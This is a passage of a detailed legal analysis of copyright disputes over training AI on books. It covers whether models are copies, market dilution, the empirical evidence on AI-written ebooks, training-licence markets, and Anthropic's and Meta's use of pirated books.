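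Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But a reader could not assemble the scattered fragments without already owning the book, and the experiments probably cost thousands of dollars. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in copyright lawsuits hoped to cite the paper as evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out what counts as valid proof of extraction, partly to help judges assess expert testimony about it.

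The better studies support neither side's general account. Researchers can recover little or nothing of most books from the models, as developers say. But some models contain nearly all of some famous books, so developers are wrong to say that models contain only patterns. An author who argues memorisation against a developer will need evidence about a particular book in a particular model, which also makes the argument hard to make in a class action.

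### Whether a model is itself a copy

If a model has memorised a book, the model may be an infringing copy of it. This matters most for models that people can download, because the developer could be distributing the book along with the model. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from a single website in May 2025. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed and can order infringing copies destroyed. They also think a developer would have a strong fair use defence if its model had memorised books but produced only non-infringing text.

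Courts in Munich and London gave different answers in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that manages songwriters' rights sued over lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich court held that the outputs and the memorised lyrics inside the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI had appealed by the time Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

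*Getty Images v. Stability AI* concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London disagreed, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the works is not a copy of them. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that question.

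The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts made different findings about what the models contained. The Munich court found that the chatbot could repeat song lyrics, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Neither court applied US fair use doctrine, so a US judge who agreed with the Munich court that a model contains copies would still have to decide, as Judge Alsup did, whether the purpose of the copies excused making them.

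## Whether competition from AI-written works counts as harm

The two judges disagreed most sharply about the sales authors might lose when people use chatbots to write competing books. Judge Alsup held that copyright law does not protect authors from this loss, while Judge Chhabria thought it would often decide the case in their favour. Many more authors can argue that they face this loss than can argue that a chatbot gives readers their books for free, because researchers have recovered little or nothing of most books from the models they tested.

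### Copies, imitations and lawful rivals

A novelist can lose sales to AI in three ways. Readers may get the text of the novel from a model. They may buy an AI-written book that follows the novel so closely that it infringes copyright. Or they may buy an AI-written book in the same genre that copies nothing that copyright protects.

Counting copies and infringing imitations as harm is uncontroversial. Judge Alsup said authors could bring a different case over them, and Meta itself held that a model's outputs cause relevant harm if they infringe. The dispute is about AI-written works that compete with authors' works without infringing them, an effect Judge Chhabria called market dilution.

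### The case for counting lawful rivals

Under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider how the copying affects the "potential market for or value of" the original. Congress did not limit this to harm caused by a second infringing work. The word "value" is even broader, because a book can lose value without anyone copying it again.

Taken literally, though, the statute's words would cover too much. A harsh review that quotes a novel can reduce the novel's value, but *Campbell* excludes that kind of harm. Supporters of the market dilution theory therefore need to treat a sale lost to a lawful rival as substitution, as Judge Chhabria did.

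The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025, a few weeks before the two rulings. The report said that AI-written works can crowd out the human-written works the models were trained on. According to Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split*, the Office thinks courts should consider how widespread use of AI might erode the incentive to create, even if the harm has not fully arrived. The statute supports considering future harm, because it refers to the "potential" market. The Office's report is advisory, so judges are free to disagree with it.

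Supporters can now also point to *Ross*. Judge Bibas counted the threat to Westlaw's business as market harm even though Ross's customers never saw a headnote, and the Third Circuit affirmed his ruling. That makes it hard to argue that competition from a product counts only if the product's output infringes. But Ross was a single company selling a direct replacement for Westlaw, and a judge could accept that result without agreeing that a million unrelated novels harm the market for any particular novel.

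### The case against

Opponents reply that copyright has never protected authors from lawful competition. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's example of Julia Quinn, who writes the *Bridgerton* romances. The foundation argued that if readers buy AI-assisted romances that don't infringe, "Julia Quinn has no right under copyright law" to keep those books off the market. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition".

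The observation about Quinn's rights is correct, but it doesn't defeat her claim. She would be suing over the copying of her own books, which copyright does reserve to her, and would use the sales of rival books only as evidence of that copying's effect. The copyright blog Copyhype calls the "non-infringing competition" argument a logical fallacy. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, gives a fuller version of the reply. It locates any liability in "the massive upstream copying that enabled the competing outputs" and accepts that competition without copying infringes nothing.

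In its September 2026 filing, the Justice Department called the dilution theory "deeply flawed". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department argued that *Warhol* requires courts to analyse each use separately, so the works people generate with a model are irrelevant to whether training it was fair. It also argued that a new work in the same genre as an old one does not cause the kind of market harm the fourth factor covers.

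The argument from *Warhol* is awkward for developers because they cite models' outputs when doing so helps them. Edward Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, which criticises the Copyright Office for adopting an untested theory, argues that training is more transformative because people can use the finished models to create new, non-infringing works. If those works count in the developer's favour under the first factor, it is difficult to see why a court should ignore them under the fourth. The department's second reason is stronger. It rests on a view of copyright's purpose that no precedent squarely refutes.

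The Justice Department did not speak for a united government, since the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, had taken the opposite view. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), found that the filing had surprised key agencies.

No court had based a fair use ruling on dilution before June 2025. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's note, Judge Chhabria answered the lack of precedent with a policy argument about new technology and cited no earlier dilution case. The novelty is a reason for caution, but it proves little by itself because earlier copying technologies could not write books.

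Authors Alliance put the worry better when it told the court hearing the OpenAI cases that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A romance writer might download 500 pirated romances to learn the trade and then publish one of her own. The downloads may well infringe, but few lawyers would count her book's sales as harm caused by the downloads. Judge Chhabria could distinguish her case only by saying that one book is too few to matter. His rule therefore depends on the amount of competition, and he did not say how much is too much.

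For this reason, Mass Law Blog predicts "administrative chaos", with rival experts arguing over how similar AI-written works must be, how many there must be, and over what period, before they count as substitutes. It also calls the theory circular because the copyright owner defines the market it claims to have lost. That criticism applies to the claim for lost training licences but not to this theory, since a market for romance novels exists whether or not anyone sues over it.

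*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, raises the most difficult problem by arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harms that fall on authors collectively. Each author owns the copyright in particular books, and a model trained on every novel except hers would write almost as well. Her book therefore adds next to nothing to the competition from AI-written works, although all the books together may add a great deal.

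Judge Chhabria avoided this problem by comparing the real world with one in which developers train on no copyrighted books. The fourth factor gives him some support, because it covers the effects of widespread copying. But he was stretching that rule, because courts have usually applied it to many people copying the plaintiff's work, whereas most of the copying that improves a language model is of other people's work.

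Judge Chhabria cited Sag as arguing that only infringing outputs matter, but in the 2026 brief Sag allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. That suggests a middle position, in which an author could complain about rival works that draw readers away from her work in particular, but not about a general glut of AI-written works.

### A worked example

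In a hypothetical genre, readers buy a million books a year, and one novelist sells 10,000 of them. AI-written titles then take a fifth of the genre's sales. If readers still buy a million books in total and every human author loses the same share of sales, the novelist now sells 8,000 copies a year, 2,000 fewer than before.

Of those 2,000 sales, 20 went to books that copied her text, 80 to imitations close enough to infringe, and 1,900 to lawful rivals. Suppose also that models trained without any copyrighted books would have written duller novels, and that AI titles would then have taken only 11% of the genre's sales. She would have lost 1,100 sales, all to lawful rivals. Training on copyrighted books therefore accounts for 800 of the 1,900 sales she lost to lawful rivals.

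| Where the lost sales went | Copies lost | Judge Alsup would count | Judge Chhabria would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books that copied her text | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Infringing imitations | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Lawful rivals that owe the sale to training on copyrighted books | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Lawful rivals that would have won the sale anyway | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 900 |

Judge Alsup's column assumes a different case, over infringing output, which he said authors could bring. In *Bartz*, his total would be zero because the plaintiffs alleged no such output. Judge Chhabria's total is about a tenth of the 8,900 copies the author in the example would have sold if the models had trained without copyrighted books. It is unclear whether he would consider that enough, because he never said what percentage would "substantially" diminish a market.

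The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If cheap AI titles encourage people to read more, the genre's sales might rise to 1.25 million copies. AI titles could then sell 250,000 copies, a fifth of the total, while human authors still sold a million between them, and the novelist might lose nothing. A one-fifth market share for AI titles therefore doesn't show that human authors have lost a fifth of their sales. Any loss would also be uneven in practice, because readers who look for a particular author are less likely to switch.

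The 11% is the hardest figure to prove, because it describes models that don't exist. If models trained without copyrighted books would have taken 19% of the genre's sales, the novelist would have lost 1,900 sales to lawful competition, and Judge Chhabria would count none of them as harm. An expert could try to estimate the figure by training two otherwise identical models, one with copyrighted books and one without, and testing whose novels readers would buy. This would be expensive, and the developer controls most of what the expert would need.

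The novelist would also have to show that the defendant's own model can write novels of this kind. Judge Chhabria pointed out that a developer might configure a model so that it cannot produce book-length text. Mass Law Blog calls the proof he demands "nothing short of monumental", a description that seems fair for a single author with one publisher's sales records.

### What has happened to the book market

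Economists have since collected some of the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month by late 2025.

The figures come from the January version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. They sampled more than 333,000 titles to represent the ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They also collected every release in eight subject categories since 2008, about 479,000 books, to follow individual authors' careers. Amazon does not publish sales figures, so they measured how much people read a book by the number of readers who had rated it.

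The revised paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, and that readers used these books less than other books. Average usage and ratings fell, but so many books came out that the number with a modest readership rose. Authors who were already publishing before language models arrived released more books and kept up their output of books without AI text.

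This last finding is a problem for the theory of dilution, which predicts that authors who earn less will eventually write less. But it doesn't show that authors' earnings have held steady. A novelist whose books each sell fewer copies may keep writing two a year for several years before she gives up. In an earlier revision, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI "has not displaced" authors active before language models. The current wording, about stable output, is a weaker claim and fits the data better.

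They have also become less confident that readers gain much. In January they estimated that AI could eventually raise the benefit consumers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. In a later revision they put the gain at 7% for 2025, and in the current one they say only that it was modest. Courts also consider the public benefits of the copying under the fourth factor, and a small gain for readers would do less to offset authors' losses.

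Chakrabarty and colleagues measured sales directly, using a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out titles that had hardly sold and matched the sample to daily sales records from one of the five largest publishers. They ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of it.

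These books made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of sales in the period around each book's launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, the same figure as in the invented novelist's genre. A few sold very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in a year. It is therefore no longer plausible that readers ignore AI-written fiction.

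Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample contains no book published before 2023. The first quarter includes only that quarter's releases, while the last includes releases from thirteen quarters. The catalogue would have grown thirteen-fold even if people had published at a constant rate. Most novels also sell best when they are new, so revenue per book would have fallen as the sample aged, with or without AI.

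A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at each book's revenue from advance orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. Among books in which Pangram found no AI text, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. Because these averages exclude AI titles, low-earning ones cannot have lowered them. This is the best evidence so far that human authors are earning less per book while the number of AI titles grows.

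The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. It compares different books released in different years, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associational. They argue that a general slump is an unlikely explanation, because revenue for books without AI text rose 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group where AI text appeared latest and least. But this is only one of eight genre groups, and fantasy may have been in fashion. Successful authors may also have started using AI, which would have removed them from the category of books without AI text and lowered its average revenue, even if no reader had switched to a competing book.

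The researchers also counted phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, and 37.7% of the text of the top 50 without any AI text. This fits the idea that models get part of their commercial appeal from the wording of existing books. But the difference is only 7.3 percentage points, and the measure cannot show that anyone copied a particular book.

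Neither study addresses Judge Chhabria's comparison with models trained without copyrighted books. The studies also don't show which company's model wrote the AI titles, which any single defendant will want to know.

The evidence of causation is better for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed in places that a new technology affected and in places it did not. They found that generative AI crowded out images made without it, while the quality and variety of images on sale improved. This supports Judge Chhabria's prediction of severe effects on images. However, buyers often need only a serviceable image, and they may be more particular about novels.

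### Whether training on an author's books makes a better rival

One experiment comes closer to making the missing comparison. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers with master's degrees in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Junot Díaz, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. They gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing which ones AI had written.

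At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, and their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers already leaned towards the AI passages on quality.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. Trained readers reversed their verdict and preferred the AI passage for quality an estimated 58% of the time, while general readers preferred it 70% of the time. Trained readers preferred it for fidelity to the author's style 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. Fine-tuning the model and generating the raw text for a whole novel cost a median of $81 per author, excluding the human work of turning the text into a publishable book.

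So training on an author's books can make a model much better at competing with that author, as Judge Chhabria presumed. Evidence like this might also answer Sag's objection, because it ties the harm to one author's works rather than to the training data as a whole.

The experiment still doesn't isolate harm caused by the general training at issue in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. ChatGPT had already gone through general training before the researchers fine-tuned it, so they compared a trained model with a more specialised one. A developer could even use the result in its own defence, arguing that general training left the model unable to satisfy expert readers and that the damage came from a separate step somebody else chose to take. Readers' preference for a 450-word passage in a blind test also doesn't show that they would buy a novel, and they might choose differently if the cover said a machine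 had written it.

### How courts have handled dilution since June 2025

Judge Chhabria's support for dilution did not affect the outcome of *Kadrey*, and the Third Circuit did not need the theory to rule against Ross. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others had told that court that dilution was a "recognized and compelling" harm in AI training cases, although no plaintiff had yet won such a case on that theory. Ritti and Whitford thought the judges' questions at the hearing suggested an interest in dilution as well as substitution, but the exchange they quote, in which Ross's lawyer conceded, "We would be competing with them," concerned a direct competitor.

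The OpenAI litigation in New York is a more direct test. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November 2026. Kang cites a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that at least 44 of them discussed dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that the better the company's models became, "the more worried genre fiction authors will become" about losing sales on Amazon. The remark shows that someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but not how many sales any author has lost.

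The book authors in that litigation can no longer cite the study of Amazon sales. Its lead author, Tuhin Chakrabarty, was one of their expert witnesses. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to bar the authors from citing it and contended that the authors' lawyers had paid for it. The lawyers' clients and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On 2 October the authors gave notice that they would no longer rely on the study. Four days later, Judge Stein granted the motion in a single paragraph and also struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

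The order hurts those authors in practice, but it does not decide the dilution question. Judge Stein noted that nobody had opposed the motion, and he did not address the funding dispute, the quality of the research or any other evidence of market harm. The order covers only the class actions brought by the Authors Guild and by a group of non-fiction writers. Plaintiffs elsewhere can still try to use the study, though they will probably face the same questions about who paid for it.

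## Whether authors are owed a market for training licences

A developer that trains AI on books without permission pays no licence fees, so training could cost authors money even if no reader ever chose an AI-written book over a human-written one. The *Kadrey* authors based most of their market harm argument on these lost fees, and the *Bartz* authors claimed them too. Both judges held that the lost fees do not count as market harm under the fourth fair use factor.

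Neither judge thought it mattered whether anyone would have paid for training licences. In Bartz, Anthropic argued that negotiating licences would cost more than they were worth to it, so it would stop dealing with copyright owners or stop developing the technology. Judge Alsup wrote that the evidence could support either side's account. He assumed in the authors' favour that a market could develop, but still held that the Copyright Act does not entitle them to exploit it.

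Copyright owners reject this, and they have some official support. In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office favoured counting lost fees where licences are available, and Judge Bibas had counted them in *Ross* in February 2025.

### The circularity argument

In *Kadrey*, Meta and the authors argued at length about whether a licensing market for general trade books existed or was likely to develop. Judge Chhabria, in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the question irrelevant because the authors' claim was circular:

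1. An author says Meta harmed her by not paying for a training licence.
2. Meta owed her a fee only if it needed her permission.
3. Meta needed her permission only if its copying was not fair use.
4. Whether the copying was fair use is what the judge is trying to decide, so he cannot assume that she lost a fee.

Suppose a novelist offers to license quotations for $50 each, and a reviewer quotes her without paying. If lost fees always counted as market harm, the novelist could make the fourth factor weigh against every such reviewer just by setting a price.

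Judge Chhabria took his rule from earlier appeals decisions, under which lost licence fees do not count when the copier's purpose is transformative. In one of them, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The publisher had tried to license the posters and had paid other owners for pictures in the same book, but the federal appeals court in New York still found fair use and did not treat the offer to pay as proof that the law required payment.

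Judge Alsup's reasoning is weaker than Judge Chhabria's. He said that earlier cases had counted fees only for uses the Copyright Act reserves to owners, not for "fair uses" that an owner cannot expect to control. But he was still deciding whether training was a fair use. Excluding the fee because the copying is fair is as circular as counting it because the copying is unfair. Judge Chhabria's reasoning mostly avoids this problem, since a judge can decide under the first factor whether a purpose is transformative without considering fees.

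He excluded lost licence fees completely once he had found a transformative purpose, although he wrote elsewhere in the order that transformativeness comes in degrees. He did not say how transformative a use must be before those fees stop counting.

### The answer from *Texaco*

Copyright owners rely on the 1994 appeal decision in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which oil company scientists had copied journal articles for their desk libraries. By then, publishers were selling photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees on behalf of many publishers. The appeals court in New York accepted that counting every imaginable licence fee would be circular, so it counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". It held that photocopying licences qualified.

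Fifteen law professors defended this approach in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters against Ross (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*). They argue that the reasoning is circular only if the owner's whole complaint is that this defendant did not pay. If other people pay for the same kind of use, their payments are evidence of a market, and a judge can examine that evidence without first deciding whether the defendant needed permission.

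The professors also cite *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), in which a television show displayed an artist's quilt without her permission. She had turned down a request to license it, but the court found that a market for such licences could exist. In the TVEyes case, the court reasoned that because TVEyes's customers paid well for clips of Fox News, the company should have been willing to pay Fox for them.

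Judge Dennis Jacobs objected to the *Texaco* approach in his dissent, pointing out that the market in photocopying licences would not take shape unless courts first rejected Texaco's defence. Companies buy licences partly because they fear losing a lawsuit, so their payments depend partly on how they expect courts to rule on fair use.

*Texaco* and *Bill Graham Archives* come from the same appeals court, and both bind Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation. The usual way to reconcile them is that Texaco's scientists used the articles for much the same purpose as any subscriber, while the Grateful Dead book used the posters for a new one. But in *TVEyes*, the court found the service at least modestly transformative and still counted Fox's lost fees, so authors can argue that lost licence fees can still count when a use has a new purpose. However, TVEyes gave its customers the original footage,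 and the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no evidence that a model gave readers their books.

Judge Bibas of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware reached a similar result to *Texaco* without citing it on this point. He relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Campbell* that judges should consider markets that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". He thought the market for data to train legal AI was an obvious example.

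According to Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross had itself shown demand for training licences by paying a third party, LegalEase, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross answered that it was the only company that had used headnotes for AI. The payment shows that Ross would pay for training material, but one rejected customer is weak evidence of a market.

Aistars and colleagues reply that a copyright owner can decline to license a work without losing the right to license it. They cite a 1998 decision about an unauthorised *Seinfeld* trivia book, in which the court took the potential market for such books into account even though the show's owner had shown little interest in it.

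The *Ross* trial ruling conflicts less with the San Francisco rulings than it appears to. Judge Bibas had already found that Ross's purpose was not transformative, so Judge Chhabria's rule would not have excluded the lost fees. If judges follow both rulings, an author's claim to a training fee will depend mainly on the first fair use factor.

### Meta's and Anthropic's attempts to buy licences

Meta first tried to license books from major publishers, with up to $100 million under discussion. In October 2022 the company downloaded the shadow library LibGen to test whether its books were useful for training, and planned to license those or similar works if they were.

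Meta's negotiations with publishers went badly. Individual authors usually held the AI training rights, and no organisation licensed those rights for many authors at once. Publishers that did own the rights held them only for particular regions. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price.

In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the LibGen copies. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works available from certain publishers it had been negotiating with. Difficulty over rights therefore explains only part of the decision, because Meta could also get the same books for free.

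None of the thirteen *Kadrey* authors had ever licensed a book for training, and no company had asked them to.

Anthropic made much less effort than Meta to license books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business trouble as possible. That spring he sent "an email or two" to major publishers about training licences, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, because another large technology company soon made a deal with a major publisher. Anthropic instead bought print books and scanned them.

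This history does not support the claim that licensing books was impossible. Meta had money to spend and at least one publisher willing to name a price, while Anthropic barely tried. But the market lacked a central organisation that could sell permission for many works at once, and such an organisation was important in *Texaco*.

Meta's $100 million would have paid about $509 for each of the 196,640 books in the pirated collection Books3. It would have paid at most $20 for each of the five million or more copies that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen. At $20 a book, a developer could not afford to find and negotiate with each author separately. Anthropic's argument about costs is therefore reasonable for deals with individual authors, but much less so for deals with a publisher or agency that can license thousands of books under one contract.

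### The deals signed by late 2026

In its October 2026 brief to Judge Stein, the Copyright Alliance argued that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. It cited these deals, among others:

| Announced or reported | Copyright owner | AI company or partner | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | News |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer | OpenAI | News |
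| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | News |
| October 2025 | Universal Music Group | Stability AI | Music |
| October 2025 | Getty Images | Perplexity | Images |
| November 2025 | Warner Music Group | Stability AI | Music |
| November 2025 | Major record labels | Klay | Music |
| January 2026 | Universal Music Group | Nvidia | Music |
| August 2026 | Princeton University Press | Cashmere | Books |

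Aistars and colleagues write that Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and that the academic publisher Wiley reported $40 million in revenue from AI licences in its 2025 financial year.

Developers pay for text, pictures and music, but it is less clear how much of the money is for permission to train. In his brief to Judge Stein, Sag argues that licences that give a developer access to material, or that avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a broader market. Google's deal with Reddit is a good example of the first kind, because Reddit's users generally own the copyright in their posts and Google is largely getting a reliable supply of data. Getty's deal with Perplexity lets Perplexity display Getty's pictures in its search service, which is a different use from training. Anthropic's settlement with book authors does not help establish a training market either, since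 it covers past piracy.

Aistars and colleagues also count some arrangements that provide little evidence about training fees. One is a partnership to bring LexisNexis's legal content into the products of Harvey, a legal AI company. Another is a grant to two non-profit projects to explore AI tools for legal research.

Wiley's revenue is better evidence, because it shows that a publisher can earn a substantial amount by licensing material in bulk. But academic publishers usually acquire broad rights from their authors, and trade publishers often do not. Only one deal in the table is for books, and it was with a university press. The deals show a stronger market for news and music than for novels and popular non-fiction, the kinds of book at issue in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

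### Whether a larger market changes the answer

The growing number of licensing deals helps authors under the *Texaco* test, in which a court considers whether a market exists or is likely to develop. In 2023 a developer could plausibly say that nobody sold training licences for books. That is much harder to say now, and a judge who thinks training is only slightly transformative would have good reason to count the lost fees against fair use.

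The deals do not rebut Judge Chhabria's argument, because he was willing to suppose that a market for training licences existed. He excluded it from his assessment of market harm because authors had no right to control it. Similarly, quoting a novel in a review would still be fair use even if reviewers began paying for quotations to avoid disputes.

The market's size also depends on what courts decide. Hendrix notes that the OpenAI litigation could shape licensing markets. Judge Jacobs identified the same difficulty in 1994. If the Supreme Court held that training is fair use, developers would probably keep paying for private archives and live news feeds, but they would have little reason to buy permission to train on books they already owned. If it held that training is not fair use, sales of training licences would rise quickly. Current licence sales partly reflect developers' guesses about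 the law, so they are poor evidence of what the law should be.

A larger licensing market matters more for developers' argument that they cannot license what they need. Each bulk deal weakens that argument for publishers' catalogues. Sag, like Meta, contends that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible, and deals with Wiley or Universal do not refute that.

### Why Judge Chhabria still expected developers to pay

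Judge Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as harm, yet he expected that developers would have to pay for licences in most cases. These positions are consistent because a developer owes a fee only if the copying is unlawful, so the lost fee cannot be a reason for finding it unlawful. In his view, an author must prove some other harm, usually market dilution. If that harm defeats the fair use defence, the developer needs permission and has to pay for it.

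Judge Chhabria's prediction that developers will find a way to pay authors is weaker than his reasoning. It depends largely on developers having no free alternative, which requires other judges to accept the market dilution theory and authors to prove it. In the meantime, developers can offer authors less because both San Francisco judges ruled for the AI company on training.

The fees would also match the harm poorly. Judge Chhabria described a licence as a way to compensate owners for damage to the market for their work, but a developer will pay according to how useful the work is for training. A celebrated novelist's prose may be excellent training material, but if her readers would never switch to an AI-written book, she has almost no claim for dilution. Under Judge Chhabria's approach, a developer could probably train on her novels without paying. A writer of gardening guides, whose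 readers switch easily, could demand a fee. If a court instead applied *Texaco* to training licences, the novelist could point to what developers pay for similar books and claim that she had lost the same amount.

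## Whether it matters how the books were obtained

Judges Alsup and Chhabria agreed that authors cannot claim lost training fees, but they disagreed about pirated books. Judge Alsup ruled for the authors on piracy, although his view of training favors developers more than Judge Chhabria's does. He held that fair use did not cover the pirated copies in Anthropic's central library, and about two months later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Chhabria held that Meta's downloads were fair use because Meta made them to train Llama.

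### How the companies got the books

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic's collection began in early 2021, when co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, knowing that its books were pirated. In June 2021 Mann downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

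For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, but it kept the files. After hiring Tom Turvey in 2024, it spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic bought and scanned all nine books at issue in *Bartz*, and it already had pirated copies of six of them.

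Meta used Books3 for its first Llama models, then turned to LibGen. In early 2024 it added Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries, including LibGen and Z-Library. Meta downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive by torrenting, a form of file-sharing in which software collects pieces of a file from many users' computers. BitTorrent, the system Meta used, also uploads pieces to other users by default, both during a download ("leeching") and afterwards ("seeding"), and gives priority to users who upload. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching.

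### Scanning books that Anthropic had bought

Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training copies were fair use, wherever the books came from. He considered the scans and the pirated library copies separately.

Anthropic argued that scanning the books it had bought was fair use because it was a step towards training. Judge Alsup found the scanning fair on the narrower ground that it only changed the books' format. Anthropic was entitled to keep the books it bought, and it had destroyed each paper copy and replaced it with one digital copy that was easier to store and search. Nothing suggested that it had shared the scans outside the company.

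He found support in older cases about copying for convenience. The trial judge in *Texaco* had suggested that copying purchased articles onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch later. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about changing formats in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) because Napster's users were sharing music files. Anthropic's case was stronger than Sony's in one respect, since a home recording adds a copy and Anthropic's scanning did not.

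The authors said they could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for print ones. Judge Alsup assumed they were right, but held that copyright gives them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. He also rejected their concern that the scans might leak, because he saw no sign that Anthropic intended to share them or was unable to protect them from outsiders.

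This ruling gives developers a cheap and lawful way to get books. An author earns nothing when a shop resells a used paperback, so a developer can buy one, scan it and train on it without paying the author. But the reasoning depends on each scan replacing a purchased paper copy. A company that kept the paper books after scanning them, or scanned borrowed ones, would need a different justification.

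### The pirated library

At the hearing, Anthropic's own lawyer said that people cannot claim a research purpose and then take any textbook they want, because this would destroy the academic publishing market. Judge Alsup agreed and applied the point to Anthropic's library of pirated books, finding that all four fair use factors weighed against it.

The first factor went against Anthropic because the pirated copies replaced copies it could have bought for the same library. Under the third, almost any copying was too much, because the company had no right to hold the books. Under the fourth, the pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". Anthropic answered that one lost sale per book was too small to matter. Judge Alsup replied that he had to consider what would happen if the law allowed everyone to do this, since anyone planning to review a book could then take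 it for free.

Anthropic relied on *Sega*, but Judge Alsup pointed out that the copier in that case had bought the game cartridges first. Google had scanned books from libraries that already held authorised copies, and the image search company in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* had deleted the full-size pictures as soon as it made small ones. Anthropic had paid nothing and planned to "store everything forever". Anthropic also argued that it could have borrowed the books, or bought used copies without paying the authors. Alsup answered that it had done neither when it built the library. Buying copies later did not cancel its liability, though it might reduce the damages.

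Judge Alsup went further and considered a developer that pirates a book, trains on it immediately and then deletes it. He doubted that such a developer could ever show that it needed a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, and called this kind of piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". But he said he did not have to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies for other uses. The passage is therefore dicta, and another judge could follow his ruling on the library and still excuse a developer that pirated books only for training.

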